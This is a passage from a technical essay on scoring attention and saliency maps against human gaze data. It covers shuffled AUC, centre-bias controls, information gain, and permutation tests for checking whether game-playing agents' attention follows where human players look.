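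The ratio also explains the scores of the two maps in the table. People look at the region the object-following map marks five times as often as usual (50% against 10%). They look at the central fifth exactly as often as usual, so marking it does not help distinguish this frame's fixations from those of other frames.

Kümmerer and colleagues tested their derivations on an invented image with a known gaze density. They drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from that density and scored several maps, each derived from the same density for a different measure. Each map did best on the measure it was built for. A low shuffled AUC can therefore mean that a map has the wrong form for the measure, even when the model behind it predicts gaze well. To avoid this problem, they have each model predict a gaze density and then derive a suitable map from it for each measure. This works for models of human gaze,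 but an agent's attention map isn't a prediction of gaze, so there is no density to convert.

### How the control developed

The problem first came up in studies of what attracts the eye, before it arose in ranking saliency models. Reinagel and Zador (1999), in *Natural scene statistics at the centre of gaze*, recorded people's eye positions as they viewed natural scenes, and compared the image content at those positions with content selected at random. People looked at regions with higher contrast, where neighbouring pixels were less alike. Random selection corresponds to uniform comparison points, although the study is sometimes cited as an early step towards shuffled AUC. If photographers put high-contrast objects in the middle and people look there out of habit, contrast at the centre of gaze will be high even if contrast does not attract the eye.

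In 2003, Parkhurst and Niebur accounted for people's preference for the middle of an image by adding what they called an image-shuffled control. They compared the contrast at the places people had fixated on one image with the contrast at the same places on a different image. Both samples contained the same preference for the middle, so any remaining difference had to come from the match between gaze and picture. A difference did remain, and it was largest for patches one degree of visual angle across. Shuffled AUC uses the same idea but applies it to the output of a saliency model instead of contrast.

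Tatler, Baddeley and Gilchrist introduced the ROC curve to the study of fixations in *Visual correlates of fixation selection: effects of scale and time* (2005). They used it to measure how well image features separated fixated places from places the same people fixated on other images. This is essentially shuffled AUC, though they didn't call it that.

Carmi and Itti (2006), however, kept viewing habits out of the baseline in *Causal Saliency Effects During Natural Vision*. They recorded about 10,000 eye movements from eight people watching video clips, and paired each one with a random target drawn uniformly from the screen. They argued that people may look at the middle because striking things tend to be there, in which case a baseline that included this habit would subtract part of the effect they wanted to measure. They conceded that leaving the habit out would distort the measurement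 if it comes from the mechanics of eye movement instead, and noted that nobody knew how much each cause contributed.

The objection is fair when the question is how strongly a picture's features guide the eye, but it is weaker for comparing maps. Carmi and Itti expected viewing habits not to bias comparisons between models, but that is true only if the models' own fixed patterns are about equally strong. Hayes and Henderson's results show how much of a saliency model's score can come from its fixed pattern.

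In their 2008 paper introducing the SUN saliency model, Zhang, Tong and colleagues reversed the control by keeping the current image's fixations and swapping in other images' maps. The score then measures whether the current map has higher values at the fixated places than the other maps have there. A static map is the same for every image, so the two sets of values are identical and the score is exactly 0.5 on every image, however many fixations each has.

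This variant avoids the weighting problem, but it compares values across maps, so differences in overall brightness between frames affect the score. Ordinary AUC is unaffected by these differences because it ranks places within a single map. Many agents' maps have an arbitrary scale, or sum to 1 on every frame whether or not anything on the frame is important, so swapping fixations is usually safer than swapping maps.

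In 2011, Wilming and colleagues described taking comparison points from other images as a common method. They accepted it on the condition that researchers apply the same correction to the score for other viewers' gaze, so that readers know the ceiling. Their recordings of 48 people looking at 64 natural and 64 urban scenes show why the ceiling matters. A map of where people look in general, made from other viewers and other images, had a uniform AUC of 0.729 on the natural scenes and 0.673 on the urban ones. Other viewers' gaze on the same image reached 0.802 and 0.846. The gap between the general map and other viewers' gaze was more than twice as large on the urban scenes, where the general map scored lower.

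In *Analysis of scores, datasets, and models in visual saliency prediction* (2013), Borji, Tavakoli and colleagues made shuffled AUC the main score in a large comparison. They first tested several scores on artificial fixations clustered around the centre. Adding a border of low values to an otherwise blank map raised its uniform AUC, NSS and correlation up to a point, because the border marks the edges as unlikely places to look. Some saliency models have such a border by accident because their filters do not work properly at image edges. Neither the size of the border nor the width of a central blob affected shuffled AUC.

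They then scored 30 saliency models, a central blob and a map of other viewers' gaze on four sets of photographs. The blob beat almost every model on uniform AUC, NSS and correlation. On shuffled AUC it came last on all four sets, and its score was not significantly better than chance. Borji and colleagues describe the blob's shuffled AUC as "near 0.5", and exactly 0.5 with Zhang and Tong's swapped maps. Both descriptions fit the proofs above, because Borji and colleagues used all fixations on other images as comparison points, which gives extra weight to images with many fixations.

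### A central blob against deep networks on news images

The reversal extends beyond the older models in that comparison. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) scored six saliency models on the gaze of 2,993 American adults. They viewed news photographs at home for five seconds each while a webcam estimated their gaze position on the screen about 40 times a second. Each person saw 16 to 28 of the 83 photographs.

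Four of the models (DeepGazeIIE, two versions of TranSalNet, and UNISAL) are deep networks trained on recordings of human attention. The other two, Spectral Residual and Fine-Grained, compute a map from simple image features and were not trained on gaze data. For each photograph, Sirotkina used 2,000 comparison points, drawn either evenly from the frame or from gaze on the other 82 photographs. The table's last column gives the shuffled AUC after dividing each model's maps by that model's average map.

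| Map | Uniform AUC | Shuffled AUC | Shuffled AUC after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 0.715 | 0.502 | – |
| DeepGazeIIE | 0.692 | 0.534 | 0.552 |
| TranSalNet-Dense | 0.689 | 0.541 | 0.560 |
| TranSalNet-Res | 0.688 | 0.540 | 0.558 |
| UNISAL | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.558 |
| Spectral Residual | 0.563 | 0.522 | 0.524 |
| Fine-Grained | 0.549 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| Other viewers' gaze on the same photograph | 0.735 | 0.547 | – |

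On uniform AUC, the blob beats all six models and comes within 0.02 of the score for other people's gaze, but on shuffled AUC it falls to 0.502, below all six models. Among the four networks, DeepGazeIIE drops from first on uniform AUC to last on shuffled AUC, while UNISAL rises from last to first.

The networks' centre bias explains much of this. When Sirotkina related each map to several properties of the photographs, closeness to the centre was by far the strongest predictor of the networks' maps, while local contrast was the strongest for the two simpler models. Dividing by the average map removes a model's fixed pattern, much as the density ratio requires, and raises the networks' scores by 0.015 to 0.019. The simpler models have little fixed pattern to remove and gain only 0.002.

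After division, all four networks score higher than the map of other viewers' gaze. That map is unadjusted and still reflects the viewers' habit of looking at the middle, so the networks' higher scores don't mean they contain more information about the photographs than the viewers' gaze does.

DeepGazeIIE's shuffled AUC of 0.534 is far below the ceiling of 0.81 on Bylinskii and colleagues' photographs, but other viewers reached only 0.547 here. DeepGazeIIE therefore covered about 70% of the distance from the blob's score to the human score. In another test, on 35 of the photographs, one viewer's gaze predicted new viewers with a shuffled AUC of 0.517. Pooling eight viewers raised this to 0.533, and pooling 256 raised it to 0.550. The four networks' unmodified maps scored between 0.536 and 0.553 on the same viewers.

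The ceiling is low partly because the webcam was imprecise. Its median error was 3.7 degrees of visual angle on photographs about 30 degrees wide, compared with 0.76 degrees in a laboratory recording. Errors that large make it much harder to distinguish looks at a face from looks at the wall beside it than looks at the middle from looks at the edge, so they could also explain why the blob won on uniform AUC. Sirotkina tested this by sorting viewers by their recording error. The blob still led in the most precise tenth, whose median error was 0.84 degrees.

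Measurement error is therefore an unlikely explanation for the blob's lead, which Sirotkina attributes to how people look at news on their own screens. The networks beat the blob on uniform AUC on MIT1003, a laboratory set of natural scenes, where DeepGazeIIE scored 0.905 and the blob scored 0.828. But the pictures and viewers were different, and DeepGazeIIE and both versions of TranSalNet had been trained on MIT1003.

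The study mainly examined whether one map works equally well for every audience. Groups of viewers mostly looked at the same places, and a map built from one group's gaze predicted that group's gaze only slightly better than a map built from everyone's. The groups differed more in how long they looked at each place. In another dataset that Sirotkina analysed, museum visitors over 75 held each fixation 23% longer than visitors aged 19 to 34.

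AUC ignores how long each fixation lasts if every fixation counts once. If it is computed from raw gaze samples instead, a fixation that lasts twice as long counts twice. Sirotkina's main scores use raw samples. Using fixations instead raised DeepGazeIIE's score after division from 0.552 to 0.561. The same choice arises with Atari-HEAD, where a player who looks at one spot for 400 milliseconds leaves 400 samples there.

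## Where shuffled AUC misleads and what else can be reported

Shuffled AUC removes the credit that a map earns by matching a fixed gaze pattern, even though a map that marks the middle of the screen because people look there is accurate. Bylinskii and colleagues object that the measure "specifically penalizes models that include the center bias". If people look at an image exactly where they look at every other image, the fixations and the comparison points come from the same places, and even a perfect map scores 0.5 on that image.

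On other images, the penalty depends on how high the map ranks the fixed part. The object-following map from the earlier example marks 5% of the screen, an area that contains 50% of the current frame's fixations and 10% of those from other frames. Suppose a fixed region covering 10% of the screen also draws 30% of gaze on every frame.

| Map | Uniform AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 0.725 | 0.70 |
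| Fixed region ranked above the object | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Object ranked above the fixed region | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Marking the fixed region most strongly raises uniform AUC but lowers shuffled AUC. Marking it more faintly than the object raises both, because people look at the fixed region as often as usual but at the screen outside the region and the object less than usual. A map can therefore include the fixed region without lowering its shuffled AUC, as long as it ranks the region below the object.

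### DeepGaze II with and without its centre bias

A good prediction of gaze often does rank the middle too high for shuffled AUC. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2016), in *DeepGaze II*, built a saliency model in which the centre bias is a separate part. The model takes features from a network trained to recognise objects and gives each place *x* a score *S*(*x*). It then combines this score with the average gaze density *q*(*x*):

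$$p(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{S(x)}}{\sum_y q(y)\,e^{S(y)}}$$

The result *p* predicts where people will look. Leaving out *q* gives a map that ranks places by *p*/*q*, which is the best order for shuffled AUC.

Kümmerer and colleagues submitted both versions of DeepGaze II to a public benchmark. The version with the centre bias scored 0.88 on AUC, and the version without it scored 0.77 on shuffled AUC. The closest competitor, SALICON, scored 0.87 on AUC and 0.74 on shuffled AUC. Kümmerer and colleagues note that DeepGaze II's larger lead on shuffled AUC could be partly due to competitors leaving their centre bias in.

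In their later benchmarking paper, Kümmerer and colleagues scored both kinds of map on the MIT1003 photographs to measure how much using the wrong version lowers the score. The last column gives information gain over average gaze, in bits per fixation.

| Map from DeepGaze II | AUC | Shuffled AUC | NSS | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted gaze density | 0.884 | 0.737 | 2.49 | 0.98 |
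| Density divided by average gaze | 0.792 | 0.778 | 1.01 | −0.33 |

The same model can score well or poorly depending on which kind of map is used with each measure. If scored on its density map, DeepGaze II would have a lower shuffled AUC than SalGAN (0.756) and OpenSALICON (0.742), two weaker models scored on the right kind of map for that measure.

An agent's network doesn't output a gaze density to convert, but experimenters can still score its attention map with and without dividing it by the agent's average map. If the score is much higher with the division, a strong fixed part of the map was hiding changes that follow gaze.

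### Maps that avoid the centre

In *Revisiting Saliency Metrics*, Jia and Bruce (2020) make the opposite complaint that shuffled AUC favours maps that avoid the middle. Comparison points are concentrated there, so a map with low values in the middle gives most of them low values.

Rahman and Bruce (2015), in *Visual Saliency Prediction and Evaluation across Different Perceptual Tasks*, looked for such preferences by averaging each of 12 saliency models' maps over many images. The graph-based model GBVS was biased towards the centre, and AWS towards the edges. In predicting where people looked when they viewed photographs freely, GBVS scored higher than AWS on uniform AUC (0.782 to 0.742) but lower on shuffled AUC (0.633 to 0.645).

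A fixed preference for the edges can't produce this advantage alone, because every static map averages 0.5. But if a map also responds to the image, an edge preference can help by offsetting a central preference in the rest of the map. This brings the map's ranking of locations closer to that of *p*/*q*, so part of the "reward" is a legitimate correction. It also makes AWS's lead ambiguous, since the model may have better information about the images or just a more suitable fixed pattern.

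Rahman and Bruce remove the fixed pattern from every model before scoring. For each pixel position, they rank the values across all *N* images and replace them with 1/*N*, 2/*N* and so on up to 1, so every position has the same average. After this step, uniform and shuffled AUC gave very similar results.

### Farthest-neighbour AUC

Jia and Bruce instead change the comparison points. Their measure, farthest-neighbour AUC, takes them only from images where people looked in very different places:

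1. Blur the fixations on each image into a smooth gaze map.
2. Correlate the current image's gaze map with that of every other image.
3. Pick the *K* images with the lowest correlations.
4. Draw comparison points from the fixations on those images.

In symbols, with *F<sub>t</sub>* for the fixations on frame *t* and far<sub>K</sub>(*t*) for the *K* frames picked in step 3,

$$\mathrm{FN\text{-}AUC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{AUC}\Big(M_t;\; F_t,\; \bigcup_{s\,\in\,\mathrm{far}_K(t)} F_s\Big)$$

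Jia and Bruce used *K* = 5. If *K* includes all the other images, the measure becomes shuffled AUC again.

The change restores credit for a correct central prediction. In two of the paper's examples where people looked near the centre, maps that marked the centre scored 0.573 and 0.665 on shuffled AUC but 0.762 and 0.867 on the new measure. Two maps that wrongly marked the edges fell from 0.540 and 0.445 to 0.379 and 0.285, though their shuffled AUC scores were already close to chance or below it.

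On the 120-image Toronto set, the new measure also kept AWS ahead of GBVS, by 0.789 to 0.747.

The main drawback is that a static map no longer scores 0.5. Jia and Bruce's central blob scored 0.607, compared with 0.515 on shuffled AUC.

The blob scores higher because gaze is central in most images, so the comparison points come repeatedly from the few images where it isn't. Suppose each frame has one fixation, which lands in the central fifth of the screen on 60% of frames. If the comparison points come from the least similar frames, a static map of the central fifth scores 1 on every frame with a central fixation. On the rest, it scores 0 if the comparison points are central and 0.5 if they are not. Its average is therefore between 0.60 and 0.80.

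Farthest-neighbour AUC is also an easier test. If a game alternates between two very different situations, a map with only two fixed versions, one for each situation, could score almost perfectly without tracking any changes within either one. Reports of an agent's score on this measure should therefore include a static map's score for comparison.

### A model that beats the ground-truth map

In *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention*, Gide, Dodge and Karam (2016) show a photograph on which the saliency model BMS has a higher shuffled AUC than the ground-truth map, which is made by blurring the recorded fixations. They consider this a plain error and attribute it to the measure's weak penalty for false positives, which favours blurry maps.

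A model can score higher than the true gaze density on shuffled AUC without any error in the calculation, because the true density isn't the best map for this metric. On an invented image whose true density Kümmerer and colleagues knew, that density scored 0.842, while the same density divided by average gaze scored 0.876.

The complaint that shuffled AUC barely penalizes false positives is harder to answer. Gide and colleagues added a little background activity to one copy of a ground-truth map and a lot to another, and the two had almost the same shuffled AUC. An agent's map could likewise put much of its weight on irrelevant parts of the screen and score almost as well, as long as the fixated places rank higher.

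Their remedy is shuffled NSS, which subtracts the map's NSS at the comparison points from its NSS at the fixations. For a two-valued map that marks a share *a* of the screen, a share *h* of the fixations and a share *f* of the fixations on other frames, it is

$$\mathrm{SNSS} = \frac{h-f}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

A static map averages 0, and the object-following map scores 0.4/0.218 ≈ 1.8. Unlike shuffled AUC, this measure assumes that the sizes of the map's values are meaningful. The two measures disagree most about maps that rank locations correctly but have a lot of background.

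### Low ceilings

If people look at nearly the same places on every frame, even a perfect map can't score much above 0.5. A score of 0.55 may then be close to the best possible, while in another game it would be poor. One remedy is to report the share of the available range that the map covers:

$$\frac{\mathrm{sAUC} - 0.5}{\mathrm{ceiling} - 0.5}$$

In Rahman and Bruce's results, the best shuffled AUC for any model was nearly the same when people viewed photographs freely (0.645) as when they searched for an object (0.649). But the ceiling, which they estimated from agreement between viewers, was 0.716 for free viewing and 0.770 for search. The best models therefore covered 67% of the range from chance (0.5) to the ceiling in free viewing, but only 55% in search.

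Estimating a ceiling is harder for games because two people playing separately rarely produce the same frame. Experimenters could show one recording to several people, but people may look at different places when watching a game than when playing it. Experimenters could also train a network to predict gaze and use its score as a lower bound on the ceiling.

### The oxygen bar in Seaquest

One objection to using shuffled AUC for agents is that the information an agent needs to play may always be in the same place, like the oxygen bar in Seaquest. This objection doesn't apply to saliency models, which are meant to predict gaze, because a fixed map offers little beyond the average gaze.

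Suppose an agent's map always marks only this bar. Its shuffled AUC averages exactly 0.5, even if the agent uses the bar to surface at the right moment every time. A second agent's map might also always mark only the bar, even though the later layers of its network don't use it. The two maps are identical, so they get the same score on any measure that compares maps with gaze.

If a map marks the oxygen bar equally strongly in every state, a score of 0.5 is no evidence of state-specific tracking. The score would rise above 0.5 if the map marked the bar more strongly when oxygen was low and players tended to look at it then. But a score of 0.5 does not mean that the bar is irrelevant to the agent, because an agent can read it equally well with constant attention.

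None of the alternative measures solves this problem, because the map never differs from its own average and adds nothing to a good estimate of where people usually look. To find out whether the agent uses the bar, an experimenter has to change the bar and see whether the agent's action changes.

### Information gain over average gaze

Information gain rewards a map for predicting gaze better than a baseline does, without requiring it to leave out the centre bias. *Information-theoretic model comparison unifies saliency metrics* (2015) proposed the approach because some existing measures expect a map to include that bias while others penalise it. For *N* fixations at places *x<sub>i</sub>* on frames *t<sub>i</sub>*, it is

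$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log_2 p_{t_i}(x_i) - \log_2 q(x_i)\big]$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the map for frame *t*, treated as a probability distribution, and *q* is the baseline. If a spot usually draws 0.5% of gaze and the map correctly gives it 2% on this frame, each fixation there gains log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A spot that gets 6% both on this frame and on average gains nothing, but a map that left it out would lose heavily whenever someone looked there.

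*How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2014) shows how much of gaze the baseline can explain. Predicting fixations from other viewers' gaze on the same photograph gained 2.1 bits per fixation over assuming that people look everywhere equally often. The baseline, average gaze on other photographs, gained 0.89 bits, leaving about 1.2 bits for models to explain. The best model tested captured 34% of that remainder, and DeepGaze II later captured 87% on the same photographs.

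The choice of baseline matters in games. Bylinskii and colleagues use a central blob as the baseline *q*, which would give a static map credit for marking a score strip at the edge. Kümmerer and colleagues use average gaze on other frames, which already includes the strip.

The measure also assumes that the map's values are probabilities of gaze, and values near zero lower the score sharply. When Bylinskii and colleagues deleted a random quarter of the above-average pixels from ground-truth maps, AUC fell only from 0.92 to 0.85, but information gain over a central blob fell from 2.50 bits to −1.78. An agent's attention weights may add up to 1, but its training doesn't make them probabilities of gaze, so a raw map could score very low because of its scale alone.

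A fairer test first converts the agent's map *M<sub>t</sub>* into a gaze prediction:

$$p_t(x) = \frac{q(x)\,g(M_t(x))}{\sum_y q(y)\,g(M_t(y))}$$

The experimenter fits *g*, a function that never decreases, on one set of frames and tests it on another. Kümmerer and colleagues fitted a similar function to saliency models, together with a centre bias. If the map adds nothing to average gaze, the best *g* is constant, *p<sub>t</sub>* equals *q*, and the gain is about 0. A static map therefore gains nothing, as with shuffled AUC. The two measures can still disagree, because information gain depends on how much more likely the map makes the fixated places, while shuffled AUC depends only on how the map ranks places.

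### Centre and mean-map baselines

A simpler option is to keep uniform AUC or NSS and report what a static map scores on the same frames. For a centre baseline, the static map is a blob whose value at horizontal distance *d<sub>x</sub>* and vertical distance *d<sub>y</sub>* from the middle of a *W* by *H* screen is

$$B = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d_x^2}{(sW)^2} + \frac{d_y^2}{(sH)^2}\right]\right)$$

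The number *s* sets the blob's width, and choosing it on separate frames keeps the comparison fair. This baseline needs no data from the agent, and it can be hard to beat. On the Toronto photographs, Jia and Bruce's blob had an AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.787 for AWS. But the blob is a weak control when the fixed gaze pattern is off-centre, as in Hot Dog Bush.

The mean-map baseline uses the agent's own fixed pattern, wherever it lies. For each frame, average the agent's maps from all the other frames, and score that average against the current frame's gaze:

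$$\bar{M}_t = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{s\neq t} M_s, \qquad \mathrm{gain} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\big[\mathrm{AUC}(M_t) - \mathrm{AUC}(\bar{M}_t)\big]$$

Both AUCs here are uniform AUCs. The calculation assumes that maps from different frames share a scale. If they don't, a few bright frames dominate the average. Rahman and Bruce avoid this by giving each map a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before averaging.

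A positive gain means that the current map predicts gaze better than the agent's average map. A gain of zero or less is harder to interpret, because the average map can score higher by covering more of the places where gaze lands, even when the current map follows gaze. Suppose an object moves between four equal patches that together make up the central fifth of the screen. On each frame, 50% of gaze goes to the object's patch and 20% to the other three combined. A map that marks only the object's patch has a uniform AUC of 0.725. The average map marks all four patches and scores 0.75, so the gain is −0.025. The object-following map still has a shuffled AUC of 0.66, because its changes follow gaze.

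Regression offers a way to separate the two contributions. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* divides each photograph into cells and predicts whether people fixate a cell from both its saliency and its distance from the centre. GBVS's values were so closely tied to that distance, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.86, that saliency could appear to predict fixations even if it had no effect of its own. For a game, average gaze in the cell could replace distance from the centre:

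$$\log\frac{P(\text{fixated})}{1-P(\text{fixated})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log q(x) + \beta_2 M_t(x)$$

If β₂ is positive, cells with higher map values receive more gaze than their position alone would predict. A static map can still have a positive β₂ if log *q* describes the effect of position poorly, so the agent's mean map is worth adding as another predictor.

### Which scores answer which question

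Uniform AUC and shuffled AUC are most useful for judging an agent's map when they are reported together, along with the mean-map baseline and an estimate of the ceiling. The other scores in the table are useful for narrower questions.

| Question | What to report | What a static map scores |
|---|---|---|
| Does the map mark places where people look, for any reason? | Uniform AUC or NSS, with the ceiling | Often well above chance |
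| Does it beat always marking the middle? | The same measure for a central blob | Can beat the blob if gaze is off-centre |
| Do the map's changes follow gaze? | Shuffled AUC, or shuffled NSS if background matters | 0.5, or 0 for shuffled NSS |
| Is the current map a better guide to gaze than the agent's average map? | Gain over the mean-map baseline | 0 |
| How much does the map add to knowing where people usually look? | Information gain over average gaze, after fitting *g* | About 0 |
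| Does the map distinguish frames with very different gaze? | Farthest-neighbour AUC, with the mean map's score | Often above 0.5 |
| Does the agent's action depend on the marked region? | The change in action when the region changes | No fixed value, since a static map can mark a region the agent uses |

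## Measuring chance for a particular agent

A static map has an expected shuffled AUC of 0.5, but it can score higher by luck. For example, the earlier static map marks the central fifth, which draws 60% of gaze. Suppose it is scored on a short clip in which the player looks at 25 places for equal lengths of time, with comparison points from the rest of the game. The map scores 0.5 if 15 of the 25 looks are central and 0.56 if 18 are. About 15% of such clips would have at least 18 central looks.

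The expected score can also differ from 0.5, as it does when crowded frames supply too many of the comparison points. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests whether video models' internal states show that they have enough evidence to answer. Shuffling the labels within groups did not always bring its scores down to 0.5 either, so the study measures a separate shuffled baseline for every score it reports.

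Redrawing the comparison points doesn't provide such a baseline. In the standard version that Bylinskii and colleagues describe, the points come from ten other randomly chosen images, and the score is an average over 100 draws. The map and fixations stay the same in every draw, so the spread of the 100 scores reflects only the choice of comparison points.

### Swapping the agent's maps

A permutation test estimates chance from the agent's own maps:

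1. Choose each frame's comparison points once and compute the agent's real score.
2. Keep each frame's fixations and comparison points, but give it the agent's map from another frame.
3. Recompute the score over all frames.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random swaps, for example 1,000 times.

In symbols, with *F<sub>t</sub>* for the fixations on frame *t*, *C<sub>t</sub>* for its comparison points and π(*t*) for the frame whose map it receives, each swapped score is

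$$S_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{AUC}\big(M_{\pi(t)};\; F_t,\; C_t\big)$$

The mean of the swapped scores is the chance level for this agent. If *b* of *R* swapped scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* that the 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the original score. If 12 of 1,000 swapped scores equal or exceed the original, *p* is 13/1,001, or about 0.013.

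Swapping a static map changes nothing, so every swapped score equals the real one and *p* is 1, even on the lucky clip. The test also accounts for unequal weights. In the earlier example, unequal weights raised a static map's score to 0.57, but the swapped scores would be 0.57 too.

The same method works with other measures, such as NSS. *Predicting eye movement patterns from fMRI responses to natural scenes* describes maps of likely gaze reconstructed from brain scans. To estimate the chance level, the experimenters shuffled the maps across images 1,000 times and recomputed NSS each time.

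### Which frames to swap

The chance level includes the effect of whatever the swapped maps have in common with the original. Swapping maps across the whole game preserves only the agent's overall mix of maps, so it controls for the fixed layout. With equal weights, the swapped maps' scores average 0.5 because each map is paired with every frame equally often, as a static map would be.

These swaps don't control for slow changes in the screen. Suppose a game has two equally long levels, with most of the action on the left in the first and on the right in the second, and 80% of fixations in each level fall on the busy half. An agent's map that marks the whole busy half throughout each level never changes within a level. Its shuffled AUC is still 0.65, because it covers 80% of the current frame's fixations but only 50% of those from the whole game.

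Another agent's map follows an enemy. The region it marks contains 50% of the fixations from the current frame, 15% of those from other frames in the same level, and 5% of those from the other level.

| Map | Real score | Mean after swaps across the game | Mean after swaps within a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the busy half | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Follows an enemy | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.525 |

The two maps look similar when compared against swaps across the game. When the swaps are within a level, the first map does no better than chance, while the second keeps most of its lead. Nikulin and colleagues took their comparison points from other frames in the same dataset, so slow changes may have contributed to their agents' scores.

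Slow changes can be worth measuring, since the first agent's map did respond to the change of level. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* makes a similar point about brain recordings, where a control that removes slow correlations may also remove some of what the experimenters want to study. Reporting both chance levels shows how much of a score comes from each timescale.

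Swaps between neighbouring frames make the chance baseline too high. At 20 frames a second, the next frame comes 50 milliseconds later, when the enemy and the player's gaze have hardly moved, so even a map that follows gaze perfectly would score almost the same after the swap. A minimum gap between swapped frames fixes this if it is longer than the time over which the map and gaze stay correlated. *Subcortical electrophysiological activity is detectable with high-density EEG source imaging*, which compared two kinds of brain recording, excluded time shifts of two seconds or less for this reason.

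The experimenter must also repeat, in each round of swaps, any selection used to get the real score. For example, Mott and colleagues' agent produces four maps per frame. If an experimenter reports only the best-scoring map, each round of swaps should also keep the best of four, because the highest of several chance scores tends to be above average.

### Two shuffle controls from 2026

In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) used a within-episode shuffle on three navigation policies that steer a robot to follow a person. They trained probes, small models that read information out of a network, to recover the camera's motion from the policies' features for two consecutive frames. For the control, they replaced the earlier frame with one from the same episode at least five steps away and left the correct answer unchanged.

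For a policy called Uni-NaVid in one set of indoor scenes, the shuffle reduced the probe's R² for forward motion from 0.89 to 0.09. Across all three policies and three sets of scenes, R² was between 0.64 and 0.94 before the shuffle and between 0.04 and 0.14 after it. The replacement frame came from the same episode, so most of the original score depended on the match between consecutive frames and can't be explained by general information about the scene.

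A score can easily differ from 0.5 even when there should be nothing to find. In another control, Zlotnikov and colleagues turned the robot suddenly and tried to read the direction of the turn from the policy's state one step earlier. At the layer farthest from chance, accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.56 across policies and scenes, and six of the nine 95% intervals excluded 0.5. Picking the most extreme layer probably explains part of the deviation.

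Hosseini, Erturk and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization*, predicted mice's movements from images of activity across the surface of the brain. To measure chance, they kept the brain activity fixed, shuffled the behaviour within each recording session, fitted a simple linear decoder to the shuffled data and tested it on real data. They repeated this 1,000 times.

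| Task and test animals | Model's R² | Measured chance R² |
|---|---|---|
| Decision task, animals used to fit the decoder | 0.512 | 0.235 |
| Decision task, new animals | 0.327 | 0.113 |
| Lever task, animals used to fit the decoder | 0.340 | −0.001 |
| Lever task, new animals | 0.184 | −0.003 |

Shuffled data gives an R² of about 0 on the lever task. Chance is much higher on the decision task because its trials follow a common timetable, which shuffling preserves. For the animals used to fit the decoder, the model's R² is higher on the decision task, but it exceeds chance by more on the lever task (by 0.34, compared with 0.28 on the decision task). This comparison is rough because the chance scores come from a simpler decoder than the model's own.

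Different recordings of a game can also show similar events at the same times. In Atari-HEAD, Zhang and colleagues restarted the game for every trial, so the opening seconds of different trials may look similar.

### How 1,000 frames become 25 independent pieces

At 20 frames a second, 1,000 frames last 50 seconds. If the map and gaze stay correlated for about 2 seconds, or 40 frames, the recording contains about 25 independent pieces. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent pieces, so treating every frame as independent makes the error bars too small by a factor of √40, or about six.

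More generally, if ρ<sub>k</sub> is the correlation between the scores of frames *k* apart, the effective sample size of a long recording is approximately

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_k}$$

The lucky clip at the start of this section could be such a recording, with 25 looks of 2 seconds each. The static map scores either 0.7 or 0.2 on each frame, with a standard deviation of about 0.245. Dividing by the square root of the number of frames, √1,000, gives a standard error of 0.008, so the clip's score of 0.56 seems to be nearly eight standard errors above 0.5. Dividing by the square root of the number of looks, √25, gives a standard error of 0.049, which puts the score just over one standard error above 0.5.

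The permutation test has the same weakness if it shuffles frames one by one. Yuan and Shou explain that shuffling within a time series destroys its autocorrelation, the resemblance between each value and those just before it. The shuffled scores then vary too little, so false positives become common. If the spread of the shuffled scores is a sixth of what it should be, a changing map unrelated to gaze would pass a one-sided 5% test about 40% of the time.

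Neuroscientists know well that two slowly drifting signals often correlate by accident. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes how Guido Meijer showed, as satire, that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Neural activity and cryptocurrency prices both drift slowly.

The same problem may explain why some neurons seemed to encode how much an animal values each available action. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, a standard analysis of earlier recordings classed 32% of neurons as encoding these values, but only 3.6% were significantly more closely related to the values from their own session than to those from other sessions. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* later defended the existence of such signals, after checking its tests on simulated neurons that were autocorrelated but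 unrelated to the animals' behaviour. Anyone testing an attention map could run the same check with simulated maps.

Autocorrelation also matters when fitting anything to gaze data, such as the function *g* used for information gain. Zhang and colleagues advise splitting the recordings into training and test sets before shuffling, so that neighbouring frames don't end up in different sets.

### Block permutation and time shifts

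Block permutation cuts the sequence of maps into blocks longer than the correlation time and shuffles whole blocks, keeping the order of the maps within each one. A 15-minute trial played at a steady 20 frames a second has 18,000 frames, or 180 blocks of 5 seconds. The joins between blocks are still artificial, and Yuan and Shou note that such breaks make a related method, the block bootstrap, inexact. Longer blocks mean fewer joins but also fewer possible rearrangements.

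A circular shift keeps nearly the whole sequence intact. It slides all the maps along by *k* frames and moves those that run off the end back to the beginning:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{AUC}\big(M_{(t+k)\bmod T};\; F_t,\; C_t\big)$$

The real score is *S*<sub>0</sub>, and the scores at other shifts show what chance produces. With several episodes, each can shift by its own random amount, as *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* does with its many recording sessions. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) also keeps every shifted series at least 30 time steps from its original position.

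A circular shift joins the end of the recording to its beginning, which could put a late level next to the first one. Trying every possible shift doesn't make the test valid. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) points out that a circular-shift test is valid only if shifting two unrelated series leaves their statistical behaviour unchanged.

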